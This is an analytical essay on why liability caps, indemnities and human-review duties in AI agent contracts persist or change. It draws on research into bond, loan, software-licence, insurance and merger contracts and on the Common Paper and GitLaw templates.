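In addition to learning and network benefits, Kahan and Klausner pointed out in their 1996 article that the lawyer who drafts a contract has a reputation to protect. Clients can seldom judge the quality of a clause when they sign it, so they judge the lawyer by what happens later. A lawyer whose clause fails looks careless if it was unusual, but can defend a standard clause by pointing out that everyone else used it.

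They borrowed a model from the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which people follow the herd because a shared failure does less damage to a reputation. They may do so even when they expect better results from departing. In a related model by Jeffrey Zwiebel, only people with very good or very bad reputations depart from the standard. Those with very good reputations are less likely to have a bad outcome, and those with very bad ones benefit if others misjudge their ability.

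This pressure probably exists in negotiated contracts for agents. A retailer's lawyer who accepts a cap of twelve months' fees can tell the client that Cognition, OpenAI and Anthropic all use it. A lawyer who instead proposes a cap tied to the amount of money the agent can move has no such excuse if a court finds the formula unclear. A provider's in-house lawyers need the excuse less, because the standard cap protects their employer.

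The people who approve a contract may also care little about what happens years later. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes this problem in government bonds, drawing on interviews with 31 leading lawyers in the field. Officials want to raise money now and may have left office before a default. The underwriters hold the bonds only briefly and earn their fees when the deal closes. The lawyers said they would gladly bill for time spent improving the standard form, but that clients on both sides would not allow it.

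A manager who wants a refund agent running before the holiday season has a similar reason to leave the standard terms unchanged. But the problem is probably milder for agents, because a government may not default for decades, while a faulty agent can cause a large loss within weeks, when the manager who bought it is still there to answer for the loss.

Some drafters may worry about what a change would reveal. Baird notes that better language in a new bond can make the same government's older bonds look worse. If a provider promised some customers that it would pay when an agent exceeded its permissions, customers with older negotiated contracts might ask whether they lacked that protection. A provider can reduce this problem in click-through terms by changing everyone's contract at once. It might still hesitate to publish a detailed clause about deleted databases, since buyers could infer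 that its agent deletes them.

Law-firm routine, which Gulati and Scott emphasized, is a weaker reason to keep old terms when a provider drafts its own terms or a specialist publisher writes a template. *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes* (Drahozal 2024) observes that trade associations and sellers of forms are more likely than law firms to be not-for-profit and to offer specialized or industry-standard wording. A publisher can spend time on a form because the form is its product. Routine is still likely to affect law firms that handle many similar AI agent deals for a fixed fee.

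### The pull of a starting point

Kahan and Klausner also suggested that people may stick with standard terms for psychological reasons. They cited an experiment by Jack Knetsch and J. A. Sinden, who gave some participants three dollars and others a lottery ticket, then let everyone swap. Of the 38 people who received a ticket, 82% kept it, but only 38% of the 39 people who received cash exchanged it for a ticket. Participants received the ticket or the cash at random, so the two groups should have ended up with tickets about equally often. Apparently people valued a thing more because they already had it.

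In another experiment they cite, which is closer to a negotiation, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had real estate agents inspect a house and estimate its fair price, after quoting different asking prices to different agents. The average estimate was about $114,000 when the asking price was $119,900 and about $129,000 when it was $149,900. A $30,000 difference in the asking price moved the agents' estimates by about $15,000.

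A cap of 12 months' fees could influence a negotiation in the same way. A customer who raises it to 24 months may consider that a success, even though the wrongful refunds in the earlier example equalled fifteen years of fees. Kahan and Klausner presented this as a possibility, since none of the experiments involved contract terms. An asking price also provides some real information about a house, and a standard cap may provide some about what providers can afford.

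### Mistakes that survive in standard forms

A market can keep its old contract forms for decades while small and sometimes harmful changes accumulate in them. Scott and colleagues call such a change a landmine if a party has later used it to demand a better deal when a government was in financial trouble. They collected seventeen kinds over a decade of debt crises and found an average of nine per contract in a sample of 100 government bond contracts from 2020 to 2022.

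Eight of the seventeen favour the government that issues the bond. For example, many bonds let a trustee, who represents the investors, correct an obvious error in the text, but a 2012 Zambian bond let the government make any change that "in the sole opinion of the Issuer" did not materially harm the investors. Scott and colleagues doubt that investors would knowingly have agreed to this, and the wording seems too specific to be a mistake.

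Six others look like ordinary mistakes. A bond usually lets investors demand early repayment if the government defaults on other major foreign debts. Some drafters failed to limit that right, so a dispute over one firefighter's salary could in theory let investors demand early repayment of a billion-dollar bond. Lawyers took the remaining three, including the pari passu clause, from older contracts, mostly corporate ones, when they assembled the modern government bond in the early 1990s.

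The authors explain this mixture by dividing the lawyers into two groups. A few experts also handle restructurings, so they know which clauses cause trouble. A larger number only issue new bonds and tend to fill in the form quickly. One expert recalled pointing out an error to a young lawyer on the other side who was "too petrified to change anything". On this account, the experts remove mistakes that could hurt their government clients but have no reason to remove wording that helps those clients. As the authors predicted, mistakes were less common in the sample than either leftovers from older contracts or clauses that favoured governments.

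There is also some evidence that investors had not noticed the clauses. One of the authors had helped to write a series of *Financial Times* articles about landmines in the bonds of particular countries. Bond prices moved after publication in every case, which should not have happened if investors already knew about the clauses. These results are preliminary, and some of the lawyers interviewed for the study dispute its account. They said that the odd wording was a deliberate compromise and denied that anyone had slipped clauses in to gain an advantage.

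If the same process happens in agent contracts, the side with more expertise will correct the mistakes that hurt it and leave the ones that help it. That side is usually the provider, whose lawyers work with the form every day, while most customers accept it without negotiating. Cognition's clause is similar to Anthropic's but also has a disclaimer for failure to review, which would fit this pattern if Cognition started from the milder wording.

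The clauses left over from the early 1990s may be the most relevant to agents. Lawyers then were adapting an older kind of contract to create a new one, and some of the old terms were still there thirty years later. Companies are now adapting software contracts for agents in much the same way.

### Terms that people negotiate but cannot price

Some contract terms change from deal to deal but never move far from the previous deal's version. In *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman (2025) studied these terms in leveraged loans, which are large loans to companies with low credit ratings. A bank arranges the loan and then sells pieces of it to investors. Buccola and Hoffman interviewed twenty people, including lawyers for both sides, investors and staff at a rating agency. Most of each loan contract was boilerplate, but the parties negotiated about 100 terms.

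In standard economic theory, a borrower that wants a more favourable term pays for it with a higher interest rate. The people Buccola and Hoffman interviewed thought this happened for only a few of the 100 terms. An investment chief with a background in applied mathematics had tried to measure how the rest affected a loan's value, but failed because the terms interacted in too many ways. Negotiators therefore argued from recent deals. They needed little justification to ask for what a similar borrower had received the month before, but had to explain why this deal was different if they asked for much more.

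Caps on liability for agents may well be terms of this kind. If the retailer that pays $60,000 a year for its refund agent asks to raise the cap from one year's fees to five, the provider could owe up to $240,000 more. If the chance of a successful claim for the full amount is 0.1% a year, the extra cover should cost about $240. If the chance is 5%, it should cost $12,000, or a fifth of the subscription. Neither side probably has enough experience with agents to know which figure is closer, and a provider that pays few claims may not find out. The easiest argument for keeping the cap is that everyone else accepts twelve months' fees.

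The retailer and the provider stay near the usual cap because they have no better way to agree on a figure. This kind of persistence does not depend on a network benefit, since their contract would work just as well with a cap that no other company uses. A party with enough bargaining power can still change the figure. In the loan market, the most powerful private equity firms did so, sometimes quickly, and a bank buying agents for thousands of employees might do the same to a provider's cap.

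A customer's success in negotiating a concession would help other customers only if they heard about it. In the loan market, law firms keep records of past deals, and specialist services read new contracts for investors. Most concessions on AI agents are in confidential order forms. A customer who asks for a higher liability cap may therefore have little to cite except published templates and the provider's own standard terms, while the provider knows every exception it has granted.

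## How one template or supplier contract reaches many agreements

One family of published templates shows how wording for ordinary software ends up in a contract for agents.

### From a software licence to an agent contract

A committee of more than 45 commercial lawyers writes Common Paper's standard agreements, which anyone may use or modify for free. According to its *Release Notes* (2025), Common Paper issued an addendum for AI products on 12 August 2025, for use with its cloud agreement or software licence. Eight weeks later GitLaw, which runs an online library of legal documents, adapted the software licence and the addendum into a master services agreement (MSA) for AI agents. *Launching the Agentic MSA*, a guide by GitLaw's founder, Nick Holzherr, explains the main clauses to companies that build agents.

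Common Paper's *Software License Agreement* is for programs that customers install on their own systems. It requires the customer to install updates, and the provider's warranty does not cover problems caused by a missed update. Neither term makes much sense for an agent that the provider runs and updates. But lawyers often adapt old forms to new products. According to the law firm Vorys, they began turning licences for installed software into cloud contracts more than twenty years ago, and more recently adapted the cloud contracts for generative AI.

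GitLaw seems to have kept the licence's structure. In both documents, clause 7 limits liability and clause 8 contains the indemnities. Common Paper's general terms end at clause 10.16, and GitLaw adds a clause on changes in the law as 10.17. The documents differ mainly in content, which the table compares using Holzherr's guide.

| Subject | Common Paper | GitLaw |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for decisions | Customer may not use AI for regulated decisions without proper human oversight | Customer is responsible for all business decisions, including those carried out through the agent |
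| General liability cap | A multiple of 12 months' fees, with the number left blank | 12 months' fees |
| Customer's indemnity | Optional, for breach of the restrictions on use | For misuse, including failure to maintain required human oversight |
| Provider's indemnity for infringing output | Optional, with exclusions | Recommended, with similar exclusions |
| New laws that raise costs or liability | No special clause | Either side may ask to renegotiate |

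GitLaw's biggest change is to clause 1.2. In Common Paper's *AI Addendum*, the restriction in that clause applies to decisions in "a regulated industry or capacity", which would probably not include a shop's refunds. GitLaw's version classifies the agent as a tool assisting human judgment and leaves the customer responsible for every business decision, so the retailer in the earlier example would answer for all 9,000 wrongful refunds.

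Some readers objected to this classification in a Hacker News discussion. One commenter argued that a hammer's maker is responsible for defects but not for misuse, while a company that supplies a handyman is also responsible for how the handyman uses the hammer. GitLaw treats an agent like the hammer, but a customer that pays for completed refunds is buying something closer to the handyman's work.

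### The inherited cap and indemnity

Common Paper lets the parties cap the provider's liability at a multiple of the annual fees or at a dollar amount. GitLaw recommends a cap equal to the fees from the preceding 12 months, as do the terms Cognition, OpenAI and Anthropic use. This formula gives customers very little protection at the start, when they have the least experience with the agent. If the retailer pays its $60,000 a year in monthly instalments of $5,000 and makes a claim after two months, the cap is $10,000.

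GitLaw's customer indemnity for poor oversight is also based on Common Paper's text. Common Paper's addendum prohibits regulated decisions without proper oversight, and an optional clause makes the customer cover third-party claims that result from breaking such restrictions. GitLaw's version explicitly lists failure to maintain required oversight as a trigger for the indemnity. If other clauses also require oversight of unregulated decisions, GitLaw's indemnity covers more than Common Paper's.

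By default, Common Paper's licence exempts indemnities from any limit, so a party can owe much more than the cap, as under Anthropic's terms. Suppose a lender pays $60,000 a year and has agreed to the optional indemnity. If it skips a required review and a rejected applicant wins $200,000 from the provider, the lender owes the provider the full $200,000 plus legal costs. If a fault in the agent instead cost the lender $200,000 directly, the provider would owe at most $60,000 under a cap of one year's fees. The exemption applies to both sides, so the provider's indemnity for infringement is also unlimited.

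Holzherr's guide covers seven issues, including pricing and data ownership, but does not cover the customer's right to access logs or stop the agent. Clifford Chance warns that a business may lack these rights unless its contract grants them. Common Paper's licence lets the provider suspend the customer's access, but does not give the customer a matching right to halt the software while a problem is investigated.

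A template based on a different kind of contract would have produced different defaults. Mayer Brown (2026) proposes borrowing from business process outsourcing contracts, under which one company hires another to run a task such as payroll. These contracts set standards for results, so a contract for an agent might require it to process 99% of invoices correctly. If the refund agent had issued 100,000 refunds, 9,000 wrongful ones would mean an accuracy of 91%. Under a 99% standard, the retailer could prove a breach from the results alone, without showing what went wrong inside the model. The retailer would still need an adequate remedy, because a small credit against next month's bill would not replace $900,000.

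### Evidence that companies use these forms

No public contract appears to use GitLaw's template. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses it, since companies rarely publish signed agreements. Common Paper's licence makes the existence of the agreement confidential, and GitLaw may have kept that provision.

The template may reflect terms that were already common. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, GitLaw's launch partner, Paid, said that GitLaw had drawn on patterns from hundreds of agent contracts. Paid works with companies that sell agents, and neither the sample nor the method is public. If Paid is right, GitLaw collected existing terms and made them easier to copy, so finding those terms in a later contract would not prove that they came from the template.

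The evidence is clearer for Common Paper's cloud agreement, which belongs to the same family. It contains a warning that AI features are "not a substitute for human oversight", a phrase that also appears in the licence and the addendum. Rubie's *Standard Terms* reproduce the cloud agreement with this warning unchanged.

Sapeum's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), which cover a product with AI features, show how a warning can turn into a duty. Sapeum kept the phrase about human oversight and added that customers must not rely on outputs as the sole basis for legal, medical, financial, employment or similar decisions without independent human review. It set the blank cap at one year's fees. It also turned a form that companies normally sign into click-through terms for customers without a signed order form.

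A template can enter a negotiated contract almost as easily. The City of Irvine's *Order Form* for software from Fathom uses Common Paper's cloud agreement. On the form, the parties replaced the agreement's clause on feedback and usage data and turned off automatic renewal. Any standard clause they did not mention stayed in force.

These examples show that companies reuse the family's wording, but not how often. Common Paper announced in April 2025 that more than 10,000 companies had signed contracts on its platform. That total covers all its forms and predates the AI addendum. Common Paper also reported in 2024 that repeat recipients signed 52% faster on average than first-time ones. Familiarity may explain the difference, or repeat recipients may be companies that handle more contracts and would sign quickly anyway.

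An addendum can also apply an older contract's terms to AI. Common Paper offers a version of its addendum for agreements companies have already signed. The addendum contains no liability cap, so a cap the parties negotiated for ordinary software continues to apply after the provider adds AI. Digiday reports that advertising agencies similarly attach AI clauses to their client agreements when a need arises instead of automatically updating each agreement.

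### Terms that model developers pass down

A flow-down term is one that a company accepts from its supplier and must pass on to its own customers. Model developers write many of these terms, and an agent company usually has to accept them to get access to the model. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow a business and its users to use the service only if they follow Anthropic's usage policy. An agent company that builds on Anthropic's model has good reason to put the same restrictions in its customer contracts. Otherwise, a customer might put the agent company in breach by doing something the customer's contract permits.

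A supplier contract can spread a strict review duty, such as Anthropic's rule requiring qualified review of credit recommendations. A lender that buys its agent from a small software company may never deal with Anthropic, but it must follow the rule if the software company includes that rule in the lender's contract. If the software company leaves the rule out, Anthropic can act against the software company but generally has no contractual claim against the lender.

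GitLaw suggests two ways for an agent company to pass a developer's restrictions on to its customers. It can copy the developer's current rules into its contract, or it can reserve the right to update its own rules whenever the developer's policy changes. Copying gives the customer fixed rules, but if the developer later changes its policy, the agent company may be unable to comply without breaking its contract with the customer. A right to update avoids that conflict by making the customer agree in advance to any future rules.

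One developer can reach many contracts this way. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If a developer supplied 1,000 agent companies and each had 200 customers, a single new restriction could reach 200,000 customer contracts. The actual number would depend on how many agent companies passed the restriction on and how many customers had negotiated an exception.

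A vendor may pass its model supplier's restrictions on to customers without passing on the supplier's protections. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to cover some copyright claims over their models' output, but only for their own business customers. Sapeum excludes claims over AI output from its indemnity, so its customers would not benefit even if Sapeum's model supplier had made Sapeum such a promise. Sapeum also promises to try to give 30 days' notice before a model change that seriously harms a feature, but the 30-day period does not apply if the model supplier changes or withdraws the model on shorter notice.

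### Policies at a web address

A contract can include another document by referring to the web page where it appears. Cognition defines its acceptable use policy as the one "posted on Licensor's website". OpenAI's older business terms included several named policies and any other guidelines that OpenAI might provide in writing. The provider writes the policy, and the customer accepts it by agreeing to the main contract. If the contract allows later changes, the provider can change the rules for all its customers on those terms without collecting new signatures.

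Some linked documents cannot change like this. Common Paper puts a version number in the web address of its AI addendum and promises not to change version 1.0. A company that signed that version therefore keeps its text even if a later version is safer.

The same addendum has a space where the parties can attach or link to the provider's acceptable use policy. An attached policy is fixed, but it is less clear which version of a linked policy applies, because Common Paper's licence requires both parties to accept any change to the agreement. If a provider tightened its linked policy in March, a customer who signed in January could argue that the January wording still applied. The provider would reply that the customer had agreed to whatever the page contained. A sentence stating which version applies would prevent the dispute.

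One software seller in the Hacker News discussion said that far less than half of its customers insisted on locking the terms, and that the contract's value did not obviously predict which ones would. This is one seller's experience, but it suggests that even some large buyers leave the provider free to change the terms.

Quick changes can improve safety. If a flaw let outsiders trick refund agents into paying them, a provider could amend its policy the same day to require human approval of every refund above $50. Sapeum can improve its security commitments without notice, but it promises not to make them materially weaker overall without prior notice.

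The law firm FBT Gibbons compares powers of this kind to private regulation. One of its examples is Meta's 2025 change to its terms for businesses on WhatsApp, which restricted access for AI providers. The firm notes that American courts tend to worry less about one-sided terms when both parties are businesses, because they assume either could walk away. European Union rules require online platforms to give business users at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and changes made without that notice are void. Those rules protect businesses that sell through a platform, so they may not help a retailer that buys an agent for its own use.

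### Insurers' standard wording

An insurance policy can affect what a provider is willing to promise its customer, even though it does not alter the contract between them. Industry bodies such as the Insurance Services Office in the United States and the Lloyd's Market Association in London publish standard policy wording, which individual insurers can choose to adopt. A company that wants cover has to accept an insurer's policy, negotiate an exception or look elsewhere.

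Trout and colleagues find that most insurance for agents is "silent", meaning that older policies for cyber losses, professional mistakes and general liability may cover harm from an agent without mentioning agents. The insurer may not have charged for that risk, and insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI in response. A provider could therefore lose this cover at its next renewal even if its customer contracts stay the same.

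Trout and colleagues recommend that the industry bodies write common definitions and exclusions for AI, and that insurers for now exclude losses from failures at model developers, because one fault could harm many policyholders at once. Suppose an agent company has 1,000 customers, each paying $60,000 a year, and a faulty model causes every one of them a recoverable loss of more than $300,000. The company would owe $60 million if its contracts capped liability at one year's fees, and $300 million if they capped it at five years' fees. If its insurance excluded developers' failures, it would have to pay either sum itself, which is a strong reason to refuse the higher cap.

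Safeguards could spread the same way. An insurer might cover agents only if the policyholder tests them regularly and limits what they can spend, and other insurers might copy these conditions. Trout and colleagues favour using such tests to decide whom to insure and at what price. Many of them work for insurers or brokers, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit from a larger market for this insurance.

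An exclusion could reach every policy an insurer sells or renews, and many more if other insurers adopt it. It is hard to say how many agent companies such wording already affects. Trout and colleagues suggest regulators have insurers report basic figures on their AI coverage, possibly including the number of policies in force.

### AI drafting tools

AI tools could spread the existing forms faster. OpenAgreements' *Common Paper AI Addendum* is a form with 36 fields that a coding agent can fill in. The agent supplies details such as company names, while the standard terms come from Common Paper. Pramata (2024) advertised an assistant that drafts an amendment in less than a minute and keeps relevant terms from the previous agreement. RouterPlus, a marketplace for computing services that run AI models, already has AI agents send most of its contracts through Common Paper. It signed up more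 than 50 providers this way in autumn 2026.

The same technology could make it cheap to depart from a standard form. GitLaw offers an AI agent that customises its template on request. Common Paper's review tool, Gerri, compares the other side's proposed changes with rules the user has set, which can vary with the size of the deal. In October 2025 Common Paper charged $250 a month for five reviews, or $50 each. A retailer that would never hire a lawyer to negotiate a $60,000 subscription might pay that much to find out which terms to question.

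Cheap review may not lead to more varied contracts. Gerri's users can also tell it to reject a particular change every time, so a provider could use it to defend a standard cap against hundreds of customers. The tools might also vary the easy parts of a contract, such as prices and dates, while leaving its allocation of risk unchanged. Vendors' descriptions don't show which effect is stronger. A better test would compare contracts that similar companies made with and without the tools, looking separately at caps, indemnities and review duties.

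The earlier example of switching to a new clause suggests what cheaper drafting might change. If AI reduced the switching cost from 2 to zero, a company that switched alone would still lose 3, instead of 5. But the share of drafters that had to switch before the rest gained by following would fall from about 31% to about 19%.

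## How quickly standard terms change

Even before AI made drafting cheaper, some standard clauses spread through a market in a few years, while others outlasted several financial crises. Some researchers measured change by recording whether any part of a contract changed, while others counted how many new contracts included a particular clause.

### Terms that a software company controls

Mass-market software licences are a close precedent for an agent provider's click-through terms, because the seller alone writes both. Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor compared the terms of 264 such licences in 2003 and 2010 and found that 39% had changed at least one term materially, and some had changed as many as fourteen. The average licence grew by several hundred words and became more favourable to the seller.

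If every licence had the same chance of changing in any year, that chance would be about 7%:

1 − 0.61^(1/7) ≈ 0.07

At that rate, half of the licences would still have had no material change after about ten years.

A constant rate is a rough assumption, because some companies revise their terms much more often than others. Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor found that younger, larger and growing companies were more likely to change their terms, as were companies with in-house lawyers. Suppose half of the companies each have a 12% chance of changing their terms each year and the other half have a 3% chance. Over seven years, 39% of the licences would change, the same as at a constant rate. But after 20 years, 31% would be unchanged, compared with 24% at a constant rate, because most of the unchanged licences would belong to companies that rarely revise their terms.

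Changes may also come in bursts. The use of a term in the licences rose and fell with how often courts enforced it. One important ruling could therefore prompt many changes in a single year, with little change for several years before and after.

The 7% rate applies to a whole licence, so any one term would change more slowly. If a licence had 20 terms that changed independently, a 39% chance of at least one change over the seven years would mean a 2.4% chance for each term. The true figure is probably higher, because some licences changed many terms at once.

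Surveys of cloud contracts show the direction of change more clearly than its speed. Researchers at Queen Mary, University of London, first surveyed 31 contracts from 27 providers, according to Brookings' *The Terms They Are A-Changin'*. They compared surveys from 2010, 2013 and 2015 with a later one of 40 services, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. According to the summary in barnoldlaw's *Clouds* (2021), providers had become more likely to write separate terms for American and European customers, and for businesses and consumers. They had also changed their warranty and liability clauses, and their contracts had moved closer to European consumer law.

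The cloud contracts and the software licences seem to have moved in different directions. In both cases the seller could revise the terms on its own, but European law gave cloud providers a reason to make some changes that helped customers.

### Long waits in bonds and insurance

Change can be much slower when a new clause needs the support of a whole market. Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Contract Evolution*, studied more than 700 bonds that about 75 governments issued between January 1990 and July 2011. They looked mainly at how many bondholders must agree before a government in financial trouble can reduce or delay its payments. Under the old standard in New York, every bondholder had to agree, so one holdout could block a deal. A newer clause lets a large majority, typically 75%, bind the rest.

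Bonds also differ in related rules, such as whether a government may vote with bonds that it owns itself. Choi and colleagues treated each combination of five such features as a separate model and measured each model's share of the market. In New York, they found three stages:

| Period | Bonds | Share of the old standard | New models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994, before the crises | 35 | 80% | None |
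| 1995–2001, crises in Mexico, Asia and Argentina | 137 | 86% | A few, from small issuers such as Kazakhstan and Egypt |
| 2002–2011, after the crises | 284 | 17% | Several, mostly from large issuers; Mexico's took 55% |

The old standard, which dated from 1967, had a larger share of the market during the crises than before them, and in 2001, after six years of trouble, there was little sign that issuers were moving away from it. But Kazakhstan had used a 75% threshold in 1997 and Egypt an 85% threshold in 2001, and these early bonds let others see how investors reacted. When Mexico and Brazil changed their bonds in 2003, they used the same thresholds and revised some of the secondary rules. Mexico's model then spread quickly.

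A lack of alternatives does not explain the delay either. Bonds under English law had let a majority of bondholders change the terms since at least 1977, and the model from that year had 96% of the English-law market in the early 1990s. New York lawyers had this working example for 26 years before the large issuers adopted terms that allowed majority changes.

Law firms followed a similar pattern. The firms behind the first new models handled few government bonds, while some of the busiest firms in the market worked on Mexico's and Brazil's versions. Choi and colleagues suggest that established firms had little reason to risk a new clause until they expected the standard to change, and then competed to write its replacement. If agent contracts change in the same way, a small provider may test a better clause years before large providers adopt it.

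The link between crises and change partly reflects how Choi and colleagues chose their cases. They defined a shock as an event that made important people in the market question the existing wording, so they would not have counted a crisis that left everyone satisfied with the contracts. The study therefore cannot show how often a crisis leads to reform.

Standard homeowners insurance has also changed slowly. The Insurance Services Office publishes a standard policy that most American insurers follow closely. It made major revisions in 1975, 1984, 1990, 1999 and 2010, according to *The Role of Courts in the Evolution of Standard Form Contracts* (Schwarcz 2021). The revisions came six to eleven years apart, and each changed many terms at once. State regulators usually have to approve a new form, which probably adds to the delay.

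Schwarcz also found that the terms that changed had attracted about twice as many court cases as a sample of terms that stayed the same. The cases may have caused the revisions, although badly written terms might have led to both. The software licences moved steadily in the drafter's favour, but the policy's revisions widened cover about as often as they narrowed it, perhaps because of pressure from regulators or the businesses that sell the policies.

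### Clauses that spread within a few years

Merger lawyers have adopted some clauses much faster. In *Contractual Evolution*, Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley tracked several kinds of clause in 2,141 merger agreements from 2000 to mid-2020, all for deals worth more than $100 million. For each kind, they measured the share of each year's new agreements that contained it, which could rise without anyone amending an old contract.

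Some clauses have spread quickly. A seller's promise that it knew of no recent allegations of sexual harassment against its senior executives first appeared in March 2018, soon after the #MeToo movement became prominent. Within a year, 39 publicly disclosed deals contained it. The share of contracts giving New York courts the power to hear disputes rose from about 13% to more than 50% after the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to sue a company in a state where it merely did business.

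A third clause changed slowly at first, then quickly. Merger agreements usually let a buyer withdraw if something seriously damages the other company, but they list events that do not count. Before the swine flu outbreak of 2009, those lists almost never mentioned pandemics. Lawyers then added pandemics to the lists in some deals, and by 2020 more than a third of new agreements included them. *Deals in the Time of Pandemic*, which examined 1,300 deals, also found a sharp rise after COVID-19 began.

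Clauses can disappear just as fast. Some merger agreements gave the buyer the option to buy enough new shares to reach 90% ownership, which let it complete the merger without a shareholder vote. By 2008 every negotiated deal of the relevant type had this option. In 2013 Delaware, where many American companies are registered, changed its law so that buyers no longer needed 90% to avoid a vote, and the option almost disappeared.

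Other clauses, such as those setting the fee a buyer pays if the deal collapses or dealing with government review of foreign investment, rose and fell without much of a trend. Jennejohn and colleagues think lawyers include these clauses when a particular deal needs them. When the share of deals with a clause fluctuates, people may therefore be choosing terms carefully, even if the average share hardly changes over a decade.

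The evidence that Supreme Court rulings caused the jump in the New York courts clause is mixed. The increase appears to have started in 2010, but the first ruling came in 2011. A separate study by Nyarko also found no comparable response in commercial contracts generally. A contract for a refund agent is more like an ordinary commercial contract than the purchase of a large company, so the jump may be a poor guide to how quickly terms for agents will change. Jennejohn and colleagues describe their comparisons as suggestive. These can now be tested on more data, since the researchers have expanded their collection to about 7,931 agreements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New and Improved Corpus of Definitive M&A Agreements for Public Access* (2024).

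### Software contracts signed up to June 2026

The most recent evidence comes from ordinary software contracts, many of which now mention AI. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 16,140 signed agreements sent by 2,223 companies. That total includes confidentiality agreements and contracts with early test customers, so the findings on cloud service agreements come from a smaller sample. The 2026 figures cover the twelve months to June.

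In that year, 96% of the cloud agreements capped liability at one year's fees. Other terms moved much more:

| Term in newly signed cloud agreements | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the standard terms that concerns AI | Under 4% | Not given | 20% |
| Ban on training AI with the customer's data | Under 1% | 11% | 14% |
| Some claims exempt from any cap | Not given | 1.1% | 10.2% |
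| Automatic price increases | 23% | Not given | 13% |
| Liability cap of half the fees | 7% | Not given | 2.5% |
| Automatic renewal | 85% | Not given | 87% |

Growth in software with AI features explains only part of the rise in AI edits. The share of agreements that mentioned AI grew from 38% to 53% over the same two years. If all the edits were in those agreements, the share of them with an edit rose from at most 11% to about 38%.

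Through these edits, customers obtained more bans on training, but some sellers added wording that made the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of AI output. Others wrote that the customer controls how the AI behaves and is therefore responsible for what it produces. Common Paper does not report how many agreements contain these additions. The additions resemble the terms that agent providers publish, so contracts may be changing quickly in ways that leave more risk with the customer.

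Although the cap stayed stable, claims exempt from any cap became about nine times as common in one year. These claims typically involve extreme cases such as fraud or gross negligence. In the refund example, a retailer with such an exemption might recover the full $900,000 if it proved gross negligence, but would still recover at most $60,000 for an ordinary fault. Common Paper released a new version of its standard in 2025, which may explain part of the increase.

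The parties have to fill in the cap themselves and nearly all of them choose one year's fees, so the cap isn't just old wording that nobody notices. Caps of half a year's fees have become less common, which may have strengthened the standard if the companies that used them switched to a full year's fees.

Common Paper's users may not be typical, because its data include only businesses willing to start from its templates. A company that wanted very different terms would probably use its own contract. The agreements are also not fully independent, because the average company sent about seven, and a busy seller that added one sentence about AI to all its contracts could account for many edits. The figures are good evidence of change among these users but weaker evidence about the whole software market.

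### The rates side by side

The studies measure different rates of change. Whole contracts usually appear to change faster than a single clause, and a study of new deals usually finds faster change than one that also counts old contracts still in force.

| Contracts | Sample and period | What counted as change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software licences | 264 licences, 2003 and 2010 | At least one material change in the licence | 39% changed in seven years |
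| Government bonds in New York | 456 bonds, 1990–2011 | A model's share of new bonds | Old standard fell from 86% to 17% between the second and third periods |
| American homeowners insurance | One standard form, 1975–2010 | A major revision | One every six to eleven years |
| Merger agreements | 2,141 deals, 2000 to mid-2020 | Share of new deals with a clause | From almost no change to a rise of nearly 40 percentage points in a few years |
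| Cloud contracts in the Queen Mary surveys | 31 contracts at first, 40 services in the latest survey | Differences between surveys | More tailored terms after ten years |
| Common Paper cloud agreements | Part of a sample of 16,140, to June 2026 | Share of new agreements with a term | AI edits rose by at least 16 percentage points in two years |

### Why the cap stays while AI clauses move

Unlike the other studies, Common Paper's data allow a comparison between terms in the same form. Companies using that form kept one term almost fixed while they changed another, so the form itself cannot explain the difference.

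This may be partly because a ban on training is easy to add. Lawyers can insert it without changing the surrounding clauses or giving up wording that courts have already interpreted. The harassment promise and the pandemic exception were also additions. Deleting a clause can be just as easy, as the decline of automatic price increases suggests. In the bond market, by contrast, drafters had to replace a central rule.

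How quickly a term changes also depends on how much the other side gives up. A seller that agrees not to train on one customer's data can still train on data from others. If it raises its liability cap from one year's fees to five years' fees, it accepts a possible loss that neither side knows how to price. Customers have tried to change the liability cap for years. Queen Mary University of London's *Days of one size fits all cloud contracts are numbered, report finds* puts provider liability first in its list of the six most negotiated kinds of cloud term. Yet frequent negotiation does not necessarily change the usual result. In Baker McKenzie's *Cloud Survey 2019* (2019), buyers' and sellers' answers about limits on liability were consistent with those in the firm's previous survey.

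A shared event can speed up changes to standard terms, as it did with the pari passu clause. During COVID-19, every merger lawyer saw the same gap at about the same time, and the Delaware law immediately made an option unnecessary. No comparable event seems to have disrupted the one-year cap in software contracts. But an event may not be enough if powerful companies prefer the old term. The finance ministries of Mexico and Brazil were openly sceptical of the new bond clauses for years, and the market switched only after they changed their position. The large AI providers benefit from low caps, so they may resist changing them for longer than they would resist a ban on training.

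Lawyers also need to find out what others are doing. Jennejohn and colleagues built a computer model in which law firms handle one deal after another and gradually learn whether a new clause tends to be useful. When the firms suddenly received accurate information about everyone's past deals, adoption of the clause jumped. Inaccurate information generally delayed adoption, although the firms eventually corrected the mistake through their own experience.

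Merger lawyers can read many large agreements in public filings, but lawyers cannot do this with confidential agent contracts. Reports like Common Paper's could help, as long as readers do not mistake Common Paper's users for the whole market. A lawyer who saw only the 96% figure might think it pointless to ask for a higher cap, even though some large customers had obtained one privately.

### A range for agent terms

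Any estimate of how quickly terms for AI agents will change has to rely on evidence from these other contracts. It should treat published terms, negotiated wording and the liability cap separately, because they probably change at different speeds.

Published terms about an agent's actions will probably change fastest. This estimate assumes that each provider makes a change affecting who pays for an agent's actions, or who must check them, about once every one to three years. The faster rate is close to that of OpenAI, which changed its wording on human review in May 2025 and again in September 2026. Even the slower rate is well above that of the old software licences, because agent products are new and providers are still learning how customers use them. If changes occur at random at these rates, between 49% and 86% of providers would make at least one within two years.

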